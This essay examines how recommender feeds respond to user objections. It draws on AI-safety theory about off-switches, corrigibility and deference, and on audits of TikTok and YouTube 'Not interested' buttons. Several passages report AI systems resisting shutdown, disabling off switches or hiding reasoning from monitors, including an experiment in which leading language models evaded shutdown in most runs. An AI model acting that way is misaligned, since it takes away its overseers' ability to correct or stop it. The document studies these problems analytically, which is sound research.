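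Commercial recommenders don't usually choose from a short list of named explanations for what a user does. In a design like X's, the model predicts only what a user will do with each item, which is the closest equivalent to assigning an explanation zero probability. Adding the missing explanation would not be enough either. A model given the time of day might learn to predict that a user leaves at eleven, and an objective built on watch time would then favour whichever clip at five to eleven was most likely to keep her watching. To respond well to an objection, a system needs an objective that gives some weight to stopping.

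### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has an incentive to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The machine in the paper instead tries to do what is best for one particular person, doesn't know exactly what that is, and treats her decisions as evidence. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the value of a proposed action is set at random, and only the person knows it.

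The machine moves first and has three options. It can act without asking, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, which here means announcing the action and waiting for the person to allow or stop it.

For example, the machine might give the action a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to her and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
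- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a person who judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one.

Waiting for the user's decision is best because it gives the machine information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a machine of this kind never does worse by waiting for someone who always judges correctly, and that it does better whenever it is uncertain whether the action would turn out well or badly.

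People do make mistakes, though. If she errs with probability e in either direction, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

| Her error rate (e) | Value of waiting | Value of acting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Act |

The machine therefore overrides anyone whose estimated error rate is above 40%, the same probability it gives to the action being bad. In general, with the same stakes and a probability p (above one half) that the action is good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, where e is the person's estimated error rate. Waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p, so the machine defers only to people it estimates are wrong less often than it is. When p reaches 0.99, it ignores anyone it estimates is wrong more than once in a hundred decisions.

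If a user is wrong half the time about whether to interrupt the machine, it can learn nothing from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a random interruption to a lightning strike, which a machine has no reason to allow.

They also derive a formula for a machine whose beliefs about the action's value U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

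Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of value U, and the average slope E[π′(U)] measures how strongly her permission depends on whether the action is good for her. A correction is a decision that goes against the machine's best guess. The machine has more reason to wait for her decision when it is more uncertain about U (a larger σ), and less reason when its estimate of U is far from zero (a large |μ|). The paper's extreme example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

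*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version of the off-switch problem in which the person sends the machine information about her preferences. It proves that when the person is imperfect, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is somewhat uncertain about those preferences, and it warns against machine-learning models that leave uncertainty out. X's published formula accounts for uncertainty about whether our user will reply, but it gives a reply a fixed weight of 5, with no allowance for the possibility that replying is a bad sign.

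### Users who complain and stay

An ordinary feed shows the next video without requiring the user's permission. Closing the app ends the session but does not change the objective. But the operator faces a choice much like the machine's whenever it decides whether to act on complaints. It can keep pursuing its objective because it believes this is good for people, or it can let their objections stop it.

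Operators can point out that many users complain but keep using the product. Suppose 70% of the people who object to the feed still open it every day a month later. An operator that counts all of those users as mistaken, and takes 0.7 as its users' general error rate, values deference at 6 − 7 = −1, which would make letting users decide worse than having no feed.

That conclusion follows from an error rate of 0.7, but the operator estimated that rate by using engagement to judge whether objections to engagement were mistaken. People can keep using a feed on impulse, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, and still be right about the objective. If the operator instead asked the objectors a month later, away from the feed, and found that 20% had changed their minds, the error rate would be 0.2. Deference would then be worth 4, and the system would defer to the objections. The users are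 the same, so the result changes only because the operator accepts different evidence of a mistake.

Operators have better reasons for not deferring to everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who programs a machine for customers known only through market research. The designer could make the machine so unsure of itself that it always waits, but it would then be of little use. In their simulations, average value peaks when the machine is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants, and extra caution loses more value as the number of possible actions grows. A ranking system chooses between thousands of posts, so asking about each one would be impractical. Asking about the objective would be much less of a burden, since the objective changes far less often than the posts do.

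Operators and users also know different things, so overriding a user can be the best policy even if she is fully rational. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a user asks an assistant to delete files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. Code for version 2.0 crashes version 1.0, and the crash is bad enough that, if the assistant always waits for approval, a user on version 1.0 does best to refuse every time, which also blocks code that would have worked. The pair can do better if the assistant sometimes runs the code without asking. A platform could similarly argue that its data from millions of accounts shows it things no single user can see. But the assistant in this example has exactly the same goal as the user, and a platform would have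 to show separately that its goal matches its users' goals.

### Obedience and mistaken models

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), from the same research group, defends sometimes overriding people. In its model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot infers from them what she values and takes whichever action its estimate favours. Unless her orders are always the best ones, a robot that draws the ideal inference does better for her than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. As the robot learns, its obedience, defined as the probability that it follows an order, falls until it follows only the best possible orders.

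This argument is reasonable, and it fits some of what a feed does. Someone who presses "Not interested" by accident may be glad that the system doesn't drop the whole topic. But the proof assumes that the robot's model of a person's values includes her true values. Milli and colleagues also ran simulations in which the model was wrong, with ten possible actions and values that depended on ten features of each action. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they would have been with the correct model, but still did better than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots whose models lacked some features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders.

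Milli and colleagues also prove that such a robot never follows an order that no set of values in its model could justify, which resembles the zero probability in the comedy and sport example. Suppose a system assumes that the value of an evening's feed is its length in minutes multiplied by some constant, and the user asks for half an hour. If the constant is positive, a feed that lasts the whole evening is better, and if it is negative, having no feed at all is better. No constant makes half an hour better than both, so the system never provides it, however often she asks. A model that allowed for an ideal length could easily follow her request.

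One suggested safeguard is a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and checks whether its model of the person's preferences could explain each order on its own. If the model often fails, it is probably missing something that matters to the person, and the robot keeps obeying. A feed could apply a similar test to a user who sometimes quits after comedy and sometimes after sport.

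*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how such a test can fail. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, a person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the system's software records both as the same action. The system predicts her choices with perfect accuracy, passes the test, takes over, and then performs the worse action every time. Recording both praise and protest as "a comment" is the same kind of mistake, because a model can then predict comments perfectly without distinguishing objections from praise.

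Carey's main example is a programming error that removes a system's incentive to stop. The system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is a fact about the person's values that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong and the system calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the person wants. Her instruction to stop could only give the system information about θ, which no longer affects its choice. The sign is wrong and θ = 1 in 5% of cases, each with a loss of 50, which makes an average loss of 2.5. Since no outcome in the game is worth more than 2, the game's overall value is negative whatever instructions she gives.

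For a user who hates replying to provocations, the formula contains something close to a sign error. It gives her replies a weight of +5, where her own standard would give them a negative one, and more data about her replies does not change the sign.

If engineers instead wire in a stop command that works regardless of what the system has inferred, the same game becomes worth 0.9 to the person. Carey therefore argues for a small, separate stop module, simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. This is only a partial answer, because a faulty system has a reason to avoid situations where the command works if it can. But it requires only a few lines of code to be right, rather than the whole model of human values, as the off-switch result does. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether treating shutdown as evidence is a feature or a bug in a system that learns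 human values. It looks like a bug for a user whose objection is missing from the model, because the system can only use evidence to choose between possibilities that the model contains.

### When the system has finished learning

Even a system with a good model has a reason to defer only while it still has something to learn. In the off-switch example, it waits when e is less than 1 − p, and p approaches 1 as it learns. In the end, it defers only to someone who never makes a mistake. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

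The LessWrong forum page *updated deference*, which sets out the problem, adds that a capable system could foresee all this and resist in advance. Suppose the machine in the example could block its switch and study the person for a while, reducing its payoff by 1, and then know for certain whether the action is good (the figures are again illustrative). That plan is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Waiting for her is worth 6 − 10e, so the machine now overrides anyone with an error rate above 10%, down from 40%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their game, where the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the lack of any other source as a third condition for deference, alongside an uncertain machine and a reasonably rational person.

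Preventing the machine from learning doesn't solve the problem. The machine has a reason to let people take over only if it expects them to act well by the true standard. But if their behaviour reflects that standard, the machine can learn it by watching them. If it can't learn any more, it averages over its remaining uncertainty and behaves as though its goal were fixed.

Finishing learning would do no harm if the system always arrived at the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates how it might not, using a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine is uncertain about the colour and seeks human input on it, but it is certain about the paperclips. The post presents the argument as a reply from AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute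 (MIRI), to the Berkeley centre led by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game. The system that is uncertain whether the user prefers comedy or sport has the same defect. It may keep asking her and learn from every answer while remaining certain that she wants the feed.

No current feed can block its own off switch, so the argument applies more to operators than to their software. A company with ten years of logs may believe it has learned what people want and can learn nothing from a new complaint. Whether it is right depends on whether its logs could have shown that people wanted something else.

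### Systems that stop without being persuaded

Instead of persuading a system that it is wrong, designers could build one that accepts correction anyway. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. The paper sets five conditions: the system must shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only successors that obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

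They had already argued that a machine's uncertainty about its goal would not be enough to make it accept correction. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct it by saying that they are dissatisfied. The machine might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

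A system rewarded for shutting down gains by preventing the button press if the reward is lower than what it expects from carrying on. If the reward is higher, it gains by provoking a press, possibly through deliberate harm. Making the two exactly equal removes both incentives, but Carey shows that in a simple version of this scheme, a trivial benefit from avoiding the button is enough to upset the balance. Soares and colleagues reported no solution that met all five conditions.

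*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward can meet the requirements for corrigibility across a broad class of situations. It proposes keeping five goals separate and ranking them from highest to lowest priority: deference, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and the ordinary task. The weights are so far apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure of deference. In X's August formula, by contrast, any signal can be offset by others, so enough predicted likes can outweigh a user's press of "Not interested".

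Hudson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, objects that the off-switch game needs a machine that already tries to serve human values, and that building one is a hard unsolved problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a method that works on nearly any goal, good or bad. It first lets the system refuse changes without penalty, so the system has no reason to spend resources on preventing them. It then scores every action as if the system had refused the change, and adds a small bonus for accepting it.

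In Hudson's example, a machine walks to a target past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. With illustrative values, going straight there and refusing any request is worth 10, taking a detour to disable the requests is worth 9, and going straight there and accepting is worth 6. The new scoring method raises the value of this last option to 10 plus a bonus, so the machine chooses it. The method worked in small simulated grids. Instructions based on it also made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

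*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the person's message as two parts, her preferences and a shutdown command, and requires that neither affect the other. A feed built this way would not treat a command to stop after a comedy clip as evidence about her taste in comedy. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) replaces the goal of satisfying people's preferences with that of preserving their power to reach their own goals. It predicts that a machine with this goal would allow for human mistakes. The machine would also make binding commitments about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what a command will do. Few users of a feed can say what pressing "Not interested" will change, or for how long.

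The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes machines that compare only courses of action of the same length, so that they have no reason to prolong how long they run. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a test world where a machine collects coins and can extend the game from two steps to five. A machine trained this way chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long game offers. This indifference to length is a serious drawback for an autonomous agent with useful work to do, but in a feed it might be closer to what our user is asking for. A system that compared half-hour sessions only with other half-hour sessions would still try to make each one good, but would gain nothing by keeping her for a second half-hour.

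Thorstad doubts that systems will resist shutdown in the catastrophic cases that motivate much of this work. He argues that a request can change what an agent prefers to do, and is evidence that carrying on may be harmful. His dog, for example, drops what it finds on a walk when told to, although it would rather eat it. Thorstad applies this to an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen leading language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, evaded shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% or less in the two OpenAI models but only to 72% in Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting once the prompt explained how to comply or why the shutdown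 was happening.

The experiment is somewhat reassuring about systems that can read a request and the reasons for it, although it covered only one harmless task. It is less reassuring about feeds, where users usually have no way to give their reasons.

### Deference to the operator or to the user

All these designs make an assumption about whom the system should obey. Soares and colleagues count as a correction whatever the system's creators regard as one. In Hudson's account, the developer is the "principal", the party that sets the goal, and the system should accept only changes that arrive through designated channels. In the off-switch game, a single person knows what is good for her, gives the order and benefits from the result.

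On a commercial platform, these roles belong to different parties. A ranking system could meet all five conditions for corrigibility by stopping when the operator told it to and accepting every new set of weights, yet its users would be no better able to change its objective. The restriction to designated channels could even work against users, because it exists to keep outsiders from tampering with the system's goal, and users without a channel are outsiders.

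Making the system uncertain about its goal helps the user only if the uncertainty is about her interests. If the system instead tries to learn what its operator wants, the user's objection matters as evidence about the operator's interests, for instance because it predicts that she will cancel her account. If the system is confident that she will stay, it may give her objection no weight, however strongly she means it. The off-switch calculation would still be correct, but it would count the operator's gains and losses instead of hers.

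A system can defer to different people on different matters, for example to a user on whether watch time counts in her own feed and to a joint procedure on decisions that affect everyone. Obeying each user on every question wouldn't work, because some choices are shared and some wishes harm others. Nayebi's results also give a reason to keep the operator's stop button, because they show that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so a system that obeys its overseer perfectly can still do harm. His guarantee of benefit requires an overseer who stops the system whenever its action is likely to do more harm than stopping would. An operator that measures harm by lost engagement can't be that overseer for our user, because it won't notice the harm she complains of.

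Hudson's method would work equally well if one designated channel belonged to the user and covered the objective of her own feed, because the mathematics does not require the channel to belong to the developer. The operator decides whether to open that channel.

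## What the controls inside an app can change

Operators of most feeds already give users buttons and settings for shaping what appears. The ranking formula shows how much these controls can change.

### What a press of "Not interested" changes

Take the useful guide and the provoking post once more, with three of X's August weights: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −43.2 for "Not interested". Suppose the model at first gives our user a 0.1% chance of pressing "Not interested" on the provoking post, and almost no chance of pressing it on the guide. She presses the button on several posts of that kind, and the estimate rises to 0.6%. (The probabilities are illustrative.)

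| | From likes | From replies | From "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful guide | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Provoking post, before she presses | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.28 |
| Provoking post, afterwards | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.26 | 0.06 |

The button has helped her by moving the guide to first place, but it has changed only one number, a prediction about one user. All three weights are unchanged, and her predicted reply still adds 0.30 to the provoking post's score. A provoking post on a subject she has never complained about could still score 0.28, and the place she has cleared goes to whichever post now scores highest under the same formula.

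Other controls remove posts before the scoring begins. Meta's *User Control*, a list of settings for Facebook, Instagram and Threads as of March 2026, gives the example of a vegetarian who hides suggested posts containing words such as "meat" or "steak". The filter excludes these posts however many likes the system predicts for them. The system then chooses from the posts that remain to maximise the same score as before.

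### Testing the button on TikTok

Pressing a button in an app could change one person's feed a lot, even if the system's objective stays the same. TikTok is a good place to test this because it relies heavily on implicit signals and advises users that the best way to shape their feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user wants to remove something from their feed.

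Researchers used software to run TikTok accounts on simulated phones. They cloned some accounts by copying their viewing history into new ones, so that several accounts started with the same history and differed only in what they did next. In a preliminary check, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than accounts with no history.

The audit had five runs for each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting), and each run had three phases of 200 videos. A language model classified each video as on or off topic using its description, hashtags and similar text. Compared with human raters, the model missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the cooking figures are probably too low.

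In the first phase, each account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through its For You feed. It watched videos on its topic in full and skipped the rest within two seconds. The topic made up 44.5% of the feed on both the cooking and betting accounts, and 38% on the fitness accounts. On accounts that skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and betting and fitness made up 1.5% each.

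In the second phase, clones of these accounts signalled that they had lost interest. Some skipped every video. Others watched the videos on the topic and then marked each one "Not interested". Kaplan and colleagues first tried this with cooking alone, using two accounts for each kind of behaviour:

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
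| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from the share that accounts with no cooking history received. The accounts that pressed the button had also watched the videos, so in this test the explicit signal easily outweighed the implicit signal from watching. The full runs were less consistent. Pressing the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten of the fifteen, and the two worked about equally well in the other five.

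In the third phase, some accounts resumed watching the topic while matching accounts kept skipping or pressing. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse when the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its match.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after pressing "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
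| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The button gives more lasting protection than skipping, but in a third of the runs that protection ended once the account's behaviour changed. This may suit a user who has taken up cooking again, but for someone who is trying to keep away from betting and gives in one evening, a few hours of watching can undo a deliberate request. The software records the same behaviour in both cases. With only five runs per topic, the lower count for betting could be chance. The test also does not measure how close a feed came to its original state when the topic returned.

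Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users will see reductions of the same size, or that people who found the button useless are mistaken. Their accounts only watched, skipped and pressed that one button, whereas people also like, comment, share and follow. The accounts also rejected a topic more persistently than most people would, and never took up a new interest to replace it. The button is easy to miss, since users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find it. A statistically significant reduction can also be smaller than a user expected.

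### Why earlier studies of YouTube disagree

Two studies of YouTube from 2022 and 2024 show how much depends on who presses the button and what the researchers count afterwards.

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports an experiment by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed an extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every YouTube video and recommendation. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a "Not interested" message, sent a dislike, asked YouTube not to recommend the channel, or removed the video from the volunteer's watch history. In a control group, the button did nothing.

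Mozilla's methods chapter, *Quantitative study*, reports 22,722 participants between December 2021 and June 2022, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. Research assistants rated 44,434 pairs of rejected videos and later recommendations, calling a recommendation bad if it was too similar to the video the person had rejected. Mozilla's summary of the results, *Does this button work?*, reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removal from the watch history 29%, a dislike 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

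*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) used simulated users, 139 of which completed the experiment in August 2022. Each simulated user watched 40 videos from channels in one of four categories (the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right), then tried one method of removing that topic from its recommendations, up to 40 times. "Not interested" worked best, reducing the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations by 88% on average. The share fell from 42% to 2% for antitheism and from 28% to 10% for the political left.

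| Study | Who used the button | How persistently | What the researchers counted | Effect of "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricks and McCrosky | Volunteers using YouTube as usual | When they chose to reject a video | Later recommendations too similar to a rejected video | 11% prevented |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated YouTube accounts | Up to 40 times on one topic | The topic's share of the homepage | 88% lower |
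| Kaplan and colleagues | Simulated TikTok accounts | On every video the software judged to be on the topic | The topic's share of the feed | 84% lower than with continued watching, in the first cooking test |

The volunteers could reject a horror clip on Monday and watch another on Tuesday, sending YouTube conflicting signals. Liu and colleagues cite this possibility as a reason for running a more controlled test. The simulated accounts behaved much more consistently, and the researchers checked their homepages straight afterwards. Mozilla also judged recommendations strictly. If a user rejected one Fox News clip about Justin Trudeau, a later clip from the same presenter on a different subject could count as a bad recommendation. Mozilla acknowledged in its methods chapter that pressing a button once perhaps should not suppress a whole topic permanently.

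The two YouTube studies disagree much less about "Don't recommend channel", which prevented 43% of bad recommendations in one and reduced the topic's share by 49% in the other. The measures aren't exactly comparable, but the pattern would make sense if YouTube treats "Don't recommend channel" as an instruction and "Not interested" as a hint that needs repeating. *Meager and inadequate*, Mozilla's chapter on the experiment, suggests a similar distinction between instructions and preferences, but notes that YouTube does not publish how it handles either.

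YouTube objected to Mozilla's criticism. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, it said its controls deliberately do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair concern about political news, but it is less convincing when someone wants to avoid horror clips. The statement also means that Mozilla was partly testing the controls for something YouTube had not designed them to do.

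In both studies, the buttons had less effect on recommendations beside a playing video than on the homepage. Liu and colleagues found that no method had a significant effect beside a video, and they suspect that the current video largely determines which videos appear next to it. Mozilla suggests that YouTube may give a person's earlier feedback less weight once they are watching something, because it then has better information about what will keep them engaged.

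Users also have to find the button. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults and adjusted the results to match the country's YouTube users. About 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed. Of those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5. In Mozilla's experiment, people who saw the easier button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those with only YouTube's own controls. The ratio was about two to one with or without the heaviest users of the buttons, but the difference was statistically significant only without them. Mozilla found no significant difference in how much the two groups watched.

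### How quickly an audit goes out of date

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated tests that other researchers had run more than three years earlier. The earlier tests found that following a creator had the strongest effect on a feed and watching had a weaker one. In the repeat tests, run in January and February 2025, watching had the strongest effect. The earlier tests also found that watching more than 75% of a video had little extra effect, but in the repeat tests, playing a video four times had a strong effect.

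TikTok's algorithm may have changed, but Mosnar and colleagues found several other possible explanations. They requested TikTok's records of their accounts under European data protection law, and for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website. The software may therefore have been pressing buttons that had no effect. TikTok banned five of the accounts during the study and fifteen more after it ended.

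Location also looked far more important under a strict measure of similarity than under a looser one. With the strict measure, based on how many hashtags two feeds shared, feeds from different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. With the looser measure, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80 to 90% within the United States.

Kaplan and colleagues used the mobile app, so the missing records on the website do not cast doubt on their results. But as they point out, their figures describe TikTok at one point in time, so a user cannot tell from them whether "Not interested" still reduces a topic by 84%.

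### Asking for topics in ordinary language

Since late 2025, several operators have introduced controls that let people name a subject instead of reacting to one video at a time.

Instagram's version also shows users what the system has inferred about them. AFP's *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025) describes "Your Algorithm", a page that lists the topics a person seems to like, based on their viewing, and lets them ask for more or less of a subject. This is better than having to guess what the system has inferred. A user who finds "sport" on the list because she once closed the app after a comedy clip can delete it.

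On Threads, a user can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. According to Meta (2026), the request changes the user's feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. This suits a passing interest, such as a tournament, better than a lasting or private wish. Someone who wants fewer posts about drinking would have to say so publicly every three days.

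YouTube lets people type a description of a feed and pin the result to the top of the Home page. Its help page describes the feature as experimental and available in English in the United States. Social Media Today reports that a later update allowed up to eight such feeds per user. Thurrott's *YouTube Launches AI-Powered Custom Feed in the US* reproduces the examples given at launch, which include a request for guided meditations under ten minutes and one for "something different beyond my usual feed". The second comes close to an objection to how the system chooses, but heise online's *YouTube* notes that the feature works only with viewing history switched on, because it takes past habits into account.

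TikTok lets users reset their feed or use a slider to see more or less of various categories, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*. Elon Musk promised that by December 2025, X's users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking its chatbot, Grok. Tubefilter's *More AI* reported late that year that X had not yet delivered this.

The audits of TikTok and YouTube described above tested buttons and viewing behaviour, so their results do not carry over to typed requests. In an informal trial on Instagram, described in Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added some topics and was surprised by how quickly the feed changed, although Instagram had labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. One person's impression cannot show how long the change lasts or whether it would survive a relapse.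 Researchers could test this with cloned accounts, by giving two accounts the same history and typing a request into only one of them.

Tech and Social Cohesion cites a 2025 study of a system called CTRL-Rec, in which people who typed requests reported more satisfaction and control than people who had only menus or sliders. A feeling of control is worth having, but it is weak evidence about what the ranking does. The same article describes a case from the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, in which a Facebook user with health anxiety asked for "less of this" more than 100 times and still received distressing medical posts.

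### The order within a topic

Even when a topic control works perfectly, the old formula may still choose among the posts on that topic. Suppose our guitar student asks for more guitar videos, and the app adds 0.5 to the score of every post about guitars. Before the bonus, a useful lesson scores 0.15 and a quarrel about which guitarists are overrated scores 0.34. Both posts get the same bonus, so the quarrel still ranks above the lesson.

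- Lesson: 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65
- Quarrel: 0.34 + 0.5 = 0.84

Both posts now rank above the comedy clips, but the quarrel still comes first. A larger bonus would not change the order of the two posts, because it adds the same amount to both scores. She has changed the topics in her feed but not the measure the system uses to judge posts. This is an illustration, and a company could build its control differently.

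A user could try typing the objection itself, for example "choose videos I'll be glad I watched, and don't try to keep me here". A text box accepts any sentence, so it lets users express far more than a button does, but the effect depends on what the software can do with the words. If it turns each request into a list of subjects to promote or demote, "don't try to keep me here" has no effect.

None of the controls described here lets her stop the ranking from optimising for her attention. The closest options on Meta's list are a daily time limit, which reminds her when she has spent a chosen amount of time on the app, and a sleep mode, which silences notifications at night. Meta lists both separately from the settings that shape the feed. Until the reminder appears, the system can go on choosing videos as before, and she then has to stop just after it has offered her something she is likely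 to watch. Meta also offers a reverse-chronological feed, which avoids the problem by removing the personalised ranking.

The missing setting would be easy to describe. X's formula has a separate weight for predicted viewing time, and a switch could let a user set it to zero in her own feed. Replies and other engagement would still count, but she would have changed part of the objective that applies to her. The obstacle is probably commercial. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users* observes that even control over topics could reduce the use of Reels, Instagram's video feed, though the company can be reassured that few people are likely to use the option. A switch for viewing time would carry a greater risk of reducing use.

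### Which objections a control can carry

An app's controls best convey the objection that a metric is a bad measure. When someone watches a video to the end and then presses "Not interested", as Kaplan's accounts did, the operator receives evidence that viewing time overstated what the video was worth to that viewer. If many people do this, the pattern gives the operator a good reason to revise its weights. But pressing the button does not itself revise them, and the viewer cannot tell whether anyone has looked at the pattern.

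A user who thinks the operator has the wrong goal can express only part of her objection through the app's controls. A guitar student, for example, can ask for more guitar and less comedy, and she may well get it, but she cannot ask the app to count it as a success when she puts down her phone and plays. If the operator's goal is daily visits, her requests for lessons may even help the operator by showing what would bring her back.

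Users cannot press a button to object that the operator has no right to choose the metric alone, because the operator also chose which buttons exist. A control that gave users more say could answer part of this objection. In the experimental feeds where people set their own weights on values, users helped decide what their own feeds were for. However, users would still need to decide together on the weights that shape what everyone posts, and individual settings do not let them do that.

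## Opting out of the ranking and leaving the platform

A user who cannot express her objection through the platform's buttons can still refuse the ranking. She can switch to a non-profiled feed, which orders posts without using a profile of her behaviour, or close her account. Neither step makes the platform choose posts by her standard.

A user who doesn't want posts ranked by how likely she is to comment can switch to a feed ordered by date, but that feed also ignores how useful the posts are. If someone posts a useful guide at noon and someone else posts a provocation at ten past, the provocation appears first. A guitar student would see lessons whenever her teachers happened to post them. This may be enough for someone who objects to any ranking by engagement, but someone who wants a ranking by a better standard still doesn't have one.

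### The right to a non-profiled feed

In the European Union, Article 38 of the DSA requires platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large, such as Facebook and Instagram, to provide for each recommender system at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Article 27(3) covers online platforms more generally. If a platform offers several ways of ordering information, users must be able to choose and change their preferred one at any time through a directly and easily accessible control. As *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) points out, Article 27 does not oblige a platform to offer any options, so a user of a smaller service may have nothing to choose from.

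Article 38 limits the data a feed may use, but not the goal it is optimised for. A list of the country's most-watched videos would use no profile of the viewer and would still reward watch time. Users can choose a different goal, such as a more diverse feed, only if the platform offers it. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* describes a proposal to offer this choice through a menu of feeds with named purposes, including an "explorer" for unfamiliar news and a "diplomat" for news from the other political side.

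### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Meta already offered a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, but *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025) reports that the option was not prominent and that the app went back to the profiled feed after the user closed it. Moving to another section of the app could also switch the feed back. A hypothetical user who opened Instagram twelve times a day would have had to choose the chronological feed more than 4,000 times a year.

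Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, asked Meta to change this. When talks failed, it sued Meta in Amsterdam in September 2025. It used summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent provisional orders, because the Netherlands would hold a parliamentary election on 29 October.

On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta had broken the DSA. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, the court did not find it plausible that users who had deliberately chosen the non-profiled feed meant to reverse that choice by moving to another part of the app. The court also reasoned that making people choose again every time they open the app causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. It therefore treated the resets as a dark pattern, a manipulative interface design of the kind that Article 25 of the DSA prohibits. Under this ruling, ordinary use of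 the app may not cancel an explicit choice. The relapses in the audit by Kaplan and colleagues showed that ordinary use sometimes does cancel such a choice on TikTok.

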